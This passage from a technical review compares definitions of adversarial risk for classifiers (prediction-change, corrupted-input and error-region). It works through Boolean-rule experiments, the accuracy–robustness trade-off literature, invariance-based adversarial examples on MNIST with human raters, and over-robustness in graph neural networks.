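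The experiments used strings of 100 bits and 7,232 training examples, enough to guarantee a standard risk of at most 1% with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee does not cover ER, and Gourdeau and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can robustly learn this class in the ER sense once the budget grows faster than the logarithm of n. The true rules had 30 sizes: every size from 1 to 25, plus 30, 50, 75, 99 and 100. For each size, the algorithm ran 500 times, each with a new random true rule and a new training sample. The experiments used 10,000 fresh strings per learned rule to estimate the average number of flips to a failure under each definition.

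The results fall into distinct ranges. For true rules of 1 to 8 bits, FIND-S always found the exact rule, so ER robustness was infinite. For true rules of 20 to 99 bits, it almost always returned the AND of all 100 bits. PC and CI robustness were then about 50 flips, so close together that their curves can hardly be told apart, while ER robustness was roughly |c|/2. At 100 bits the initial guess happens to be the true rule, and ER robustness is infinite again. The exact expressions above give these values for the typical outcome:

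| Bits in the true rule | Typical learned rule | PC and CI robustness | ER robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The true rule | 4.0 | Infinite |
| 20 | AND of all 100 bits | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | AND of all 100 bits | 50 | 25 |
| 75 | AND of all 100 bits | 50 | 37.5 |
| 99 | AND of all 100 bits | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | The true rule | 50 | Infinite |

When the true rule is long, FIND-S keeps all 100 bits because it learns only from examples labeled 1, and long rules almost never produce any. A 20-bit rule returns 1 on about one string in a million, so only about 0.7% of training samples of this size contain such a string. As the true rule lengthens from 9 to 19 bits, the expected number of these examples falls from about 14 to about 0.01, and the learned rule changes from nearly correct to the AND of all 100 bits.

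The learned rule is still very accurate by the usual measure. For true rules of 14 to 99 bits, the average error was below 0.01%, far better than the 1% that the training set was meant to guarantee. The error is this low because the rule returns 0 on everything except the string of 100 ones, and 0 is nearly always the right answer.

That behaviour also explains the figure of 50 flips. To change the prediction, the adversary must turn every 0 in the string into a 1, and a random string of 100 bits has about 50 zeros. CI gives the same number because almost every string has a true label of 0, so a failure under CI requires the classifier to return 1. Under ER, the adversary only needs to flip the zeros among the bits in the true rule, about |c|/2 of them. The true label then becomes 1 while the classifier still returns 0, so the prediction is wrong.

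PC and CI therefore assign higher robustness to the runs in which learning failed. FIND-S had a PC and CI robustness of between 1 and about 4 flips when it exactly recovered a true rule of up to 8 bits, and 50 when it learned nothing from the data.

How much the definitions disagree depends on the budget, which the averages do not show. With a 20-bit true rule, the adversary can change the true label of 0.002% of strings with one flip, 2% with five and 59% with ten. The ER of the full AND is almost the same as these percentages, because the classifier returns 0 nearly everywhere and is wrong once the true label becomes 1. Its CI stays near one in a million at all three budgets. In absolute terms, the difference between CI and ER is therefore negligible at one flip and very large at ten. Someone who cares only about budgets too small to change the true label would learn little from the contrast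 between 10 and 50 flips.

### Experiments with the Swapping Algorithm

The second algorithm comes from Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning. The Swapping Algorithm holds one rule at a time and considers the rules that can be made from it by adding, removing or exchanging one bit. It estimates the accuracy of each on random samples. If some are clearly more accurate than the current rule, it moves to one of them at random. Otherwise, it picks among the rules that are about equally accurate, including the current one. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) analyses the same moves with a slightly higher limit on rule size. It proves that until the current rule is accurate enough, one of the moves improves it by at least ε²/9, where ε is the permitted error.

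In the experiments, Diochnos and colleagues again set ε to 1%, which limits the learned rule to ⌈log₂(3/(2ε))⌉ = 8 bits. The algorithm finds true rules of up to 8 bits exactly and returns some 8-bit rule when the true rule is longer. In that case, the learned rule returns 1 on 1/256 of the strings and the true rule returns 1 on at most 1/512, so they disagree on at most 3/512 of the strings, or about 0.6%, which is below ε.

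The differences between the definitions were much smaller than for FIND-S. For true rules of 20 bits or more, all three robustness values were nearly equal, at about half the size of the learned rule, or 4 flips. PC robustness was slightly higher than the other two, as in the three-bit example, because of the strings the classifier already gets wrong. For true rules of 9 to 19 bits, ER robustness differed somewhat more from the others. For example, if the algorithm finds eight bits of a nine-bit rule, the formulas give an ER robustness of 4.5 flips, compared with 4.0 under PC and CI.

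The two algorithms differ in whether the prediction or the true label takes fewer flips to change. Changing an 8-bit classifier's prediction takes about 4 flips on average, while changing the true label under a 20-bit rule takes about 10. The easiest way to cause an error is therefore to change the prediction and leave the true label alone, which all three definitions count as a failure. With FIND-S and the same true rule, changing the prediction takes about 50 flips and changing the true label still takes 10. The easiest way to cause an error is then to change the true label while the prediction stays the same, which only ER counts as a failure.

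The definitions can disagree more for a more accurate classifier. With a 20-bit true rule, the 8-bit classifier is wrong on about 0.4% of strings, and its three robustness values are nearly equal. The full AND from FIND-S is wrong on about 0.0001% of strings, but its three values differ by a factor of five.

FIND-S is more robust than the Swapping Algorithm on these longer rules under all three definitions, but the size of its advantage depends on the definition. For a 20-bit true rule, its robustness is about 12 times that of the Swapping Algorithm under PC and CI, and about 2.5 times under ER.

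## Why can a perfect classifier have a high risk?

A perfect classifier changes its prediction wherever the true label changes. Corrupted-input risk (CI) and prediction-change risk (PC) count that change as a failure if it happens inside the ball around the input, so a perfect classifier can have a risk as high as 1.

When h = c, the CI and PC conditions both become c(x′) ≠ c(x), so the true label function has a CI and a PC equal to the truth-change probability T_r. This is why the true rule came last under CI and PC in the four-bit table. Its error-region risk (ER) is zero at every budget, because c(x′) never differs from itself.

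Parity functions are the extreme case. A parity function adds up a chosen set of bits and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the label, so, as Gourdeau and colleagues point out, a parity function measured against itself has a corrupted-input risk of 1 at any budget of at least one flip. Parity functions aren't hard to learn, since n membership queries are enough to identify a parity function on n bits exactly.

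Every other classifier also has a high CI on parity. We can pair each string with the one that differs from it only in the first chosen bit. The two strings have different labels, and each lies in the other's ball. If a classifier returns one string's label throughout that string's ball, it mislabels the other string, so at least one string in every pair is a failure. CI is therefore at least 1/2 if all strings are equally likely. A classifier that always returns 0 achieves this minimum.

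Even when the true function has a high CI, a classifier can sometimes have a low CI without losing accuracy. Suppose half of the inputs lie at position 0 on a line with the label minus, the other half lie at position 3 with the label plus, and the true label changes at 0.5. With r = 1, the true function has a CI of 1/2, because the ball around 0 extends past 0.5. A classifier that switches at 1.5 has a CI of zero and correctly labels every input that occurs. Its ER is 1/2, because the ball around 0 includes points between 0.5 and 1, where the classifier is wrong. A CI of zero is possible here because the balls around differently labelled inputs do not overlap.

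### Budgets that favour a constant classifier

When the balls overlap, minimising corrupted-input risk can select an inaccurate classifier. Suppose 90% of the inputs lie at position 0 with the label minus, 10% lie at position 1 with the label plus, and r = 1.

| Classifier | Standard risk | PC | CI | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always minus | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Always plus | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

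No classifier has a CI below 0.1. To be safe at position 0, a classifier must return minus at both positions, so it fails at position 1 and has a CI of 0.1. If it isn't safe at position 0, its CI is at least 0.9. Minimising CI therefore selects a classifier that never detects the rarer class and has a standard error rate of 10%, even though a classifier with no errors exists. If the two positions had equal mass, the minimum CI would be 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

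In a bounded space, a large enough budget lets the adversary reach every input from every other. Any classifier that uses more than one label then has a CI of 1, because the adversary can always reach an input whose prediction differs from c(x). A constant classifier fails only on inputs with a different label, so the constant that returns the most common label has the lowest CI. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* contrasts this with ER, which the true function minimises even at this budget.

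For images, a constant classifier has the lowest possible CI well before the ball covers the whole space. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, every ball contains the uniformly grey image. A classifier must give that image some label, and all photographs of other classes are then failures under CI. With ten equally common classes, CI is therefore at least 90%, which a constant classifier achieves. The usual limit of 8/255 is about a sixteenth of this size, so the argument does not directly apply to ordinary benchmarks.

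### The model of Tsipras and colleagues

Researchers have often observed that robust classifiers are less accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust, and that the distortion measures were linearly related to the logarithm of the classification error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues saw ordinary accuracy fall by almost ten points as they gave robustness more weight in training. Neither result shows whether the cause is the definition of risk, the data or the training method.

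Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the conflict can lie in the data distribution itself. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

- The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is a normal random variable with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

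Each of the d weak features carries little information about the label, but their average predicts it well. The average has mean ηy and variance 1/d, so for η = 3/√d its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, this η is 0.03.

The adversary may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. That is too little to reverse the first feature, but enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. A classifier that relies on the average is then right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the adversary.

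Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict holds for every classifier. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature achieves both.

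The factor of 19 is the ratio between the frequencies of two kinds of input that look the same but have different labels. When an adversary shifts the weak features of inputs with label +1 to look like those of label −1, the first feature still equals +1 in 95% of cases, and the classifier must answer +1 to get these right. Unshifted inputs with label −1 look exactly the same in the 5% of cases where their first feature equals +1, and for them +1 is an error. A classifier therefore gains at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy it loses on these unshifted inputs.

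More data doesn't help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Using more pixels in standard training raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

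### The margin condition

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) respond that the definition creates the apparent conflict by penalising a classifier for changing its prediction when it must do so to stay accurate. They propose a definition that ignores perturbations that change the true label. They also ask when the old definition is harmless.

Their answer uses the Bayes rule, which assigns each input its most probable label. When labels are random given the input, no classifier has a lower standard risk, and the risk that remains is the Bayes error. The training objective is

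standard risk + λ · (CI − standard risk)

The term in brackets is the boundary error of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, and with λ = 1 the objective is CI itself. Suggala and colleagues prove that every minimiser is as accurate as the Bayes rule if some Bayes rule satisfies a margin condition. The condition is that an input has zero probability of lying within distance r of a point where the rule gives a different label, so T_r must be zero when that rule replaces c. Their Theorem 2 proves this accuracy result when the risk compares predictions with the Bayes rule's label at x, and Theorem 3 proves it when the risk uses the random label y.

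The guarantee fails if no Bayes rule satisfies the margin condition. In that case, by Theorem 4, there is a threshold λ₀ above which the minimisers are less accurate than the Bayes rule. In the two-point example, the threshold is 0.1 because the truth scores λ on the objective and "always minus" scores 0.1. Minimising CI, which means setting λ = 1, therefore gives the inaccurate classifier, "always minus".

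However, a missing margin does not by itself prove that minimising CI reduces accuracy, because Theorem 4 does not show that λ₀ is below 1. If we reduce the budget in the two-point example to 0.75, the balls still overlap and the minimum CI is still 0.1, but a classifier that switches from minus to plus at 0.8 now achieves it with no standard error. This classifier ties with "always minus" at λ = 1, and a loss of accuracy becomes unavoidable only for larger λ. At λ = 1, noise-free inputs with different labels force a loss of accuracy in this example only if they lie within r of each other, rather than within 2r.

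Suggala and colleagues tested their theorems on two squares in the plane, separated by a gap of width 2. The label is usually +1 in one square and −1 in the other, but each input has the opposite label with probability 0.3. They fitted linear classifiers to 100,000 samples. The standard risk stayed at the Bayes error of 0.3 for budgets of up to 1, which is half the width of the gap, and rose above 0.3 for larger budgets when λ was large enough.

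The labels in this experiment are very noisy, yet CI causes no loss of accuracy while the margin holds. Once the margin is gone, noise makes a constant classifier competitive at a smaller budget. At a budget r between 1 and 3, the rule that switches halfway between the squares has a CI of 0.3 + 0.7 · (r − 1)/2, and a constant has a CI of 0.5, so the constant has the lower CI above r ≈ 1.57. Without noise, this would happen only above r = 2.

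The response does not cover the model of Tsipras and colleagues under the old definition, because the margin condition fails there almost everywhere. With p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, the Bayes rule adds 2η times the sum of the weak features to about 2.94 times the first feature and takes the sign. It is wrong on only about 0.05% of inputs. But the score is typically around 18 in size and the adversary can shift it by 36 in either direction, so the adversary can change the rule's label on more than 99% of inputs. Every combination of weak features can occur, so no alternative Bayes rule has a margin and Theorem 3 does not apply. Minimising CI raises the standard error from 0.05% to 5%. Since the labels are nearly certain given the input, this loss comes mainly from how close the classes are and hardly at all from noise.

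The model is compatible with two readings of what a perturbation does to the label, and whether the loss is an artefact depends on the reading. Suggala and colleagues use the Bayes rule to define the correct label of a shifted input, so most of the adversary's shifts count as real changes of class, and their revised definition removes the conflict. In the other reading, y is a fact about the original object, so changing the features doesn't change it. For example, an employee who deserved a bonus still deserves it after someone tampers with their performance records. CI is then the right measure, and the drop to 95% is a real loss caused by the adversary.

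Suggala and colleagues also object that people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. Suggala and colleagues do not settle whether the margin condition holds for image datasets at the usual perturbation budgets.

### Ceilings from Bayes error

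If classes overlap, one can try to calculate the highest robust accuracy the data allow, as Zhang and Sun do for certified robust accuracy. Under corrupted-input risk, a point that lies in the balls of several examples may need several labels at once. To describe the combined effect, Zhang and Sun spread each example's probability evenly over its ball, which means convolving the data distribution with a uniform distribution on the ball.

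The spread-out distribution provably has a Bayes error at least as large as the original one, because averaging over neighbours can only reduce the lead of the most probable label. With a budget of 0.15 per feature, the Bayes error rose on two artificial two-class datasets, from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, whose classes are crescent-shaped, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan. The Bayes error can rise even without noisy labels. In the two-point example, it rises from zero to 0.05 after spreading along the line, because half of the plus probability lands where minus is more probable. The minimum CI is 0.1, twice the Bayes error after spreading.

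The new Bayes error is a valid lower bound on the CI of any classifier, because the worst point in a ball is at least as bad as a random one. Zhang and Sun then take the Bayes rule of the spread-out distribution and also count every input within reach of its boundary as a failure. They subtract the total error from 1 to get their upper bound on certified robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Budget per feature | Estimated ceiling | Certified accuracy reached | With neighbours' labels |
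|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% | Almost 0 |
| Chan | 0.15 | Below 40% | 32.35% | Almost 0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | About 75% | 73.78% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 60.12% | 54.26% |

The value for Chan follows from the largest reported gap between ceiling and result, 7.1 points. The last column uses a stricter definition, which combines the CI condition with one similar to ER. The classifier must also predict each neighbouring input's own label. When classes overlap, a large enough test sample almost always contains a neighbour with the opposite label, so hardly any input passes.

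The estimated Bayes error on the original data is only 3.1% to 5.2% for FashionMNIST (a set of clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10, so most of the irreducible error in the table comes from requiring a constant label rather than from noise in the data. Zhang and Sun answer the objection that image classes are well separated by pointing out that photographs lose information and that over a third of CIFAR-10 images received more than one label when people annotated them again.

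A classifier can sometimes exceed these ceilings, because the second step assumes that the best robust classifier keeps the boundary of one particular rule. A constant classifier can do better. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −5 and 5, the label is plus from −0.3 to 0.3 and minus elsewhere, and r = 0.5. The formula gives an irreducible error of 16%, but "always minus" has a corrupted-input risk of only 6%. The lower bound from the first step still holds, because the Bayes error of the spread-out distribution is 5%.

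There is also reason to doubt the 67.49% ceiling for CIFAR-10, which was calculated at a budget of 2/255. The top entry in the 2021 RobustBench snapshot had 66.58% robust accuracy under attack at 8/255, a budget four times as large. Robust accuracy can only stay the same or rise as the budget shrinks, so that network probably exceeds the ceiling at 2/255, unless the attacks missed many failures. Part of the problem may be that Zhang and Sun had to estimate the density of images from samples, which is very difficult with thousands of pixel values.

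The ceiling is much higher if a few bad points in the ball are acceptable. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, allow a share κ of the ball to have a different prediction. They prove that the highest achievable accuracy then lies between the ceilings for full robustness and for ordinary accuracy, and that it rises with κ. For the best classifier of this kind and a budget per feature, an input that passes the test is certain to have a constant prediction only within a smaller budget of

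r · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

where n is the number of features. With κ = 0.1, this is 0.55r for two features but only about 0.0005r for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The requirement of a constant label almost disappears, and existing training reached nearly 91% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 2/255. Much of the estimated loss thus depends on the words "some x′" in the definition of CI.

### Finite samples and limited classifiers

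Accuracy can also fall when every perturbation preserves the label and a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear regression without noise. The learner has too few examples to determine all the coefficients, and it picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data.

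Suppose the true coefficients of two features are 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. The learner sets both to 0, which is right for the second. It then receives a correct example in which both features equal 1, so the target is 1. The smallest coefficients that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first coefficient has halved, but the second is now wrong. If the features have population variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Robust training also adds correct examples and can increase the error in the same way.

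This kind of loss disappears with enough data, unlike the one in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. But Tsipras and colleagues had found, especially on handwritten digits, that adversarial training improved accuracy when data were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. The two findings may show different stages of the same pattern. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. For perturbations large enough to change the true label, Min and colleagues prove that the conflict between accuracy and robustness persists even with infinite data.

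Another explanation, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to Nakkiran (2019), is that the available classifiers may be too simple to be both accurate and robust. They consider this incomplete for deep networks, which can fit even random labels. Capacity still seems to matter in practice, since Suggala and colleagues found that larger networks lost less accuracy in adversarial training on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

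One way to see how much of the loss is avoidable is to keep CI as the criterion and add data. Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra images and a second network then trains robustly on all of them. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
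| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the same images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them, and robust accuracy is also higher with them. The extra images therefore removed about two fifths of the loss, with no change to the definition or the budget. For small rotations and shifts of the image, adversarial training did not reduce standard accuracy even without extra data (95.0% against 94.6%). Label changes within the ball can therefore explain at most a few points of the loss on CIFAR-10, and a still larger dataset might reduce that loss further.

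## Why can an insensitive or wrong classifier have a low risk?

Prediction-change risk (PC) is zero for any classifier that never changes its prediction, even one that is always wrong. Corrupted-input risk (CI) counts wrong predictions on ordinary inputs, but it also counts a correct prediction as an error if a perturbation has changed the true label. A classifier that ignores relevant differences between inputs can therefore have a lower CI than one that responds to them.

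### Wrong predictions that never change

A constant classifier is the extreme case, with a PC of zero at every budget. If it always answers "ship" on a collection of cat and dog photographs, it is wrong about every picture but still has the lowest possible PC. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call a constant model "trivially perturbation-robust" in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

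A classifier that isn't constant can also have a low PC risk, because under PC every stably wrong input counts as safe. If a spam filter lets through a scam message and every permitted rewording of it, the message is not a failure under PC, even though it gets through unchanged.

Correcting a mistake can therefore increase prediction-change risk. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for every input in the ball around a photograph of a dog, and a developer corrects the answer for that photograph alone. Moving to a neighbouring input can now change the prediction from "dog" to "cat", so the photograph becomes a failure under prediction-change risk. Under corrupted-input risk, it was a failure both before and after the correction.

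CI removes this fault, because it counts every misclassified input as a failure. For a classifier that always returns the label k, CI equals the standard risk at every budget:

CI = Pr[c(x) ≠ k]

A classifier that always predicts the same class can have a very low corrupted-input (CI) risk if the other classes are rare. For example, if 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a classifier that never reports fraud has a CI risk of 1% and a robust accuracy of 99%.

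A detector that finds 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate transactions has a standard risk of about 0.6%. If an adversary can change its prediction on 2% of the transactions it labels correctly, its CI is about 2.6%, more than twice that of the constant classifier, which detects no fraud. The detector has the higher CI even if no perturbation changes a true label, because CI, like ordinary accuracy, weights each class by its frequency. CI on the fraudulent transactions alone is 100% for the constant classifier and about 12% for the detector, if the changeable predictions are spread evenly over the two classes.

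### Predictions that stay the same when the truth changes

The true label can change inside the ball while the prediction stays the same, as with the rules that FIND-S learned. Only error-region risk (ER) counts this as a failure. If h labels the original input x correctly, researchers call the altered input x′ an *invariance-based adversarial example* and say h is *over-robust* at x.

A short argument shows that this error is unavoidable for a classifier with a low CI when true labels often change. Take an input whose true label changes at some x′ in its ball. If h is right about x′, its prediction differs from c(x), which is a CI failure. If h is wrong about x′, that is an ER failure. Every such input is therefore a failure under at least one of the two definitions, so

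CI + ER ≥ T_r

where T_r is the truth-change probability. If T_r is high, a proof that CI is low is also a proof that ER is high.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples using an image classifier that can be run backwards. The network turns an image into a list of numbers and chooses the label from only a few of them, one score per class. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet photographs, where all 1,000 class scores stayed the same. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% and 30.4% of two standard networks. A similar attack revealed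 the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet152.

They trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using every relevant feature once a few of them predict the label. In one experiment, they added a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the class. A standard network made no errors on the training data but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel, because it had learned to use the pixel and largely ignore the digit.

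The changes in the reversed images had no size limit, so the experiment does not measure risk within a ball. In a later study, the changes had a size limit and people judged the true labels.

### Altered digits and human raters

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 100 test digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. For each one, a program searched the training digits of other classes, including rotated, shifted, sheared and resized versions of them, for a close match. It then changed the test digit to resemble the match, without using any of the classifiers that the researchers planned to test.

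One kind of budget limited the number of pixels that could change. The program grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and tried subsets of them, while a generative model scored how much each result looked like a digit of the new class. Successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The other kind of budget let any pixel change by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand.

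Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Method | Budget | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Number of pixels | 55% |
| Program | 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 per pixel | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 per pixel | 88% |

All raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so these were not ambiguous. However, the 55% and 21% may be somewhat too high. A first version of this study appears in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which gives the same percentages in a table but only 48 and 14 digits under the 70% rule in its text.

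Tramèr and colleagues then tested the classifiers on the digits whose class had changed according to the raters. The next table shows how often each classifier agreed with the raters on these digits, alongside its robust accuracy under an ordinary attack, measured against the original labels. The Binary-ABS classifier reduces each pixel to black or white before comparing the image with a model of each digit.

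| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with raters at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with raters at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two robust classifiers agreed with the raters on none of the altered digits at 0.3. Binary-ABS shows one way this can happen. It converts each pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so a change of less than 0.5 rarely moves one across the threshold. The conversion protects the prediction against small changes, but it can also erase a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for a person.

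The comparison with the undefended network is less certain because the agreement rates come from only about 21 digits at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. Also, in the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with the raters on 0% of the digits at 0.3, rather than 33%. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with the raters on the altered digits.

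The most direct test used a network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) with a certified robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. Across all 100 digits that the program altered at this budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the raters only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with the raters 12% of the time.

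The certificate is mathematically correct and proves that CI is at most 13%. If the hand-edited digits are typical, at least 88% of test digits have a different true label somewhere in the ball. The inequality above then implies that ER is at least 75%, and this bound doesn't require running the network on altered images. The 88% estimate is rough because it comes from 50 digits and relies on the raters' majority label being the true one.

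A better distance between images would help only partly. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by storing one example per class and picking the class of the nearest one. Finding the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

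### Why over-robust classifiers do well on test data

One might expect a classifier that misses real changes of class to make many errors on ordinary test data too. Tramèr and colleagues explain why it need not with an artificial problem. Leaving out some noisy features and a small amount of label noise, it has two features:

- The first is +1/2 for one class and −1/2 for the other, and its sign determines the true label.
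- The second is +1 or −1. It has little connection with the class in the world at large, but it matches the class more than 99% of the time in a cleaned-up dataset.

A classifier that uses only the second feature has robust accuracy above 99% on this dataset when the adversary can change each feature by up to 0.99, because a change of that size can't reverse a 1. But a change of just over 0.5 reverses the first feature, and therefore the true label. So at a budget of 0.99, the classifier has a CI below 1% and an ER of 100%.

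Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST contains features like the second one. The number of bright pixels should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel barely affect it. Making the training data more varied by adding rotated and shifted digits led networks to agree with the raters more often, though those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

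### Over-robustness on graphs

Graphs, unlike digits, are hard for human raters to judge. A node classifier assigns a class to a member of a network, such as a social media user, from the member's own features and its links to others. The adversary adds or removes links. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for raters by generating graphs from a known probability model. This let them calculate a node's most probable class before and after every change and use it as the true label.

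Their graphs have 1,000 nodes in two equally common classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, so a typical node has about four links. Each node also has 21 numerical features. A parameter K measures the distance between the two classes' feature averages, relative to the noise. The researchers generated ten training graphs for each value of K and tested classifiers on 1,000 new nodes per graph.

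With so few links per node, small budgets often change the true label. These are the shares of nodes for which an attack found such a change:

| Budget | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 14.3% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Two links | 35.9% | 25.7% | 0.7% |
| Four links | 76.5% | 66.6% | 3.4% |
| The node's number of links plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 9.1% |

At K = 5, the features alone nearly determine the class, so changing the links has little effect.

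A classifier that ignores the links corresponds to the constant classifier here, because the adversary cannot change its predictions. At K = 0.5, the best such classifier labels 59.0% of nodes correctly, compared with 90.3% for the best classifier that also uses the links. The classifier that ignores the links has a PC of zero and a CI of 41% at every budget. The one that uses them has a PC and a CI of about 100% at the largest budget in the table, where an attack can change the most probable class of practically every node.

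Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness as the share of a classifier's robustness that lies beyond the point where the true label changes. For example, if a prediction withstands five link changes but only the first three preserve the true label, the share is 2/5. They measured each node's robustness relative to its number of links, then averaged over nodes. For a graph convolutional network, a common type of node classifier, the share was 30.3% at K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's number of links. It fell to 20.9% when the classifier also used the known labels of neighbouring nodes, with no loss of accuracy. All the graph neural networks they tested were over-robust when the links mattered for the class.

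These percentages depend on the attack. The 30.3% comes from a deliberately weak attack, which adds links to nodes of the other class with similar features. Nettack, a stronger attack, changes predictions sooner, and the percentage for the same network fell to 11.4%. The usual measure of robustness ranked the classifiers consistently with the measure that accounts for label changes when attacks were strong, but the rankings could differ significantly when attacks were weak.

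Nobody knows the exact rule behind the labels of real graphs, so the evidence from them is indirect. In the Cora-ML dataset, the median prediction for a node with a single link withstood more than ten link changes. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust of these predictions are over-robust.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2025 exclude perturbations that change the true label, so an accurate classifier isn't penalised for changing its prediction with the label, but an over-robust one isn't penalised for failing to do so. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same, and counts an input that is misclassified before any perturbation as a failure. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) defines a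 "consistent robust error" that excludes every perturbation that changes the score behind the true label. Under either definition, a constant classifier fails only on the inputs it already misclassifies.

An example from Jacobsen and colleagues shows which errors such definitions miss. The two classes are spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of its coordinates. It is almost 100% accurate on ordinary points. No movement along the inner sphere changes its prediction, so a search for label-preserving changes finds no failure there. But enlarging the ten ignored coordinates can move an inner point to the outer sphere, which changes its true class without changing the prediction.

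*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) looks for large changes to an image that leave the model's original label unchanged. It uses an ordinary gradient-based attack, with the model's own correct prediction as the target class. The resulting images transfer between network architectures much less well than classical adversarial examples do. The paper calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against these large ones, and notes that nobody has yet applied the methods for measuring human perception to this setting. Photographs therefore still have no equivalent of the MNIST rater study at these perturbation sizes.

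### How far the usual defence goes

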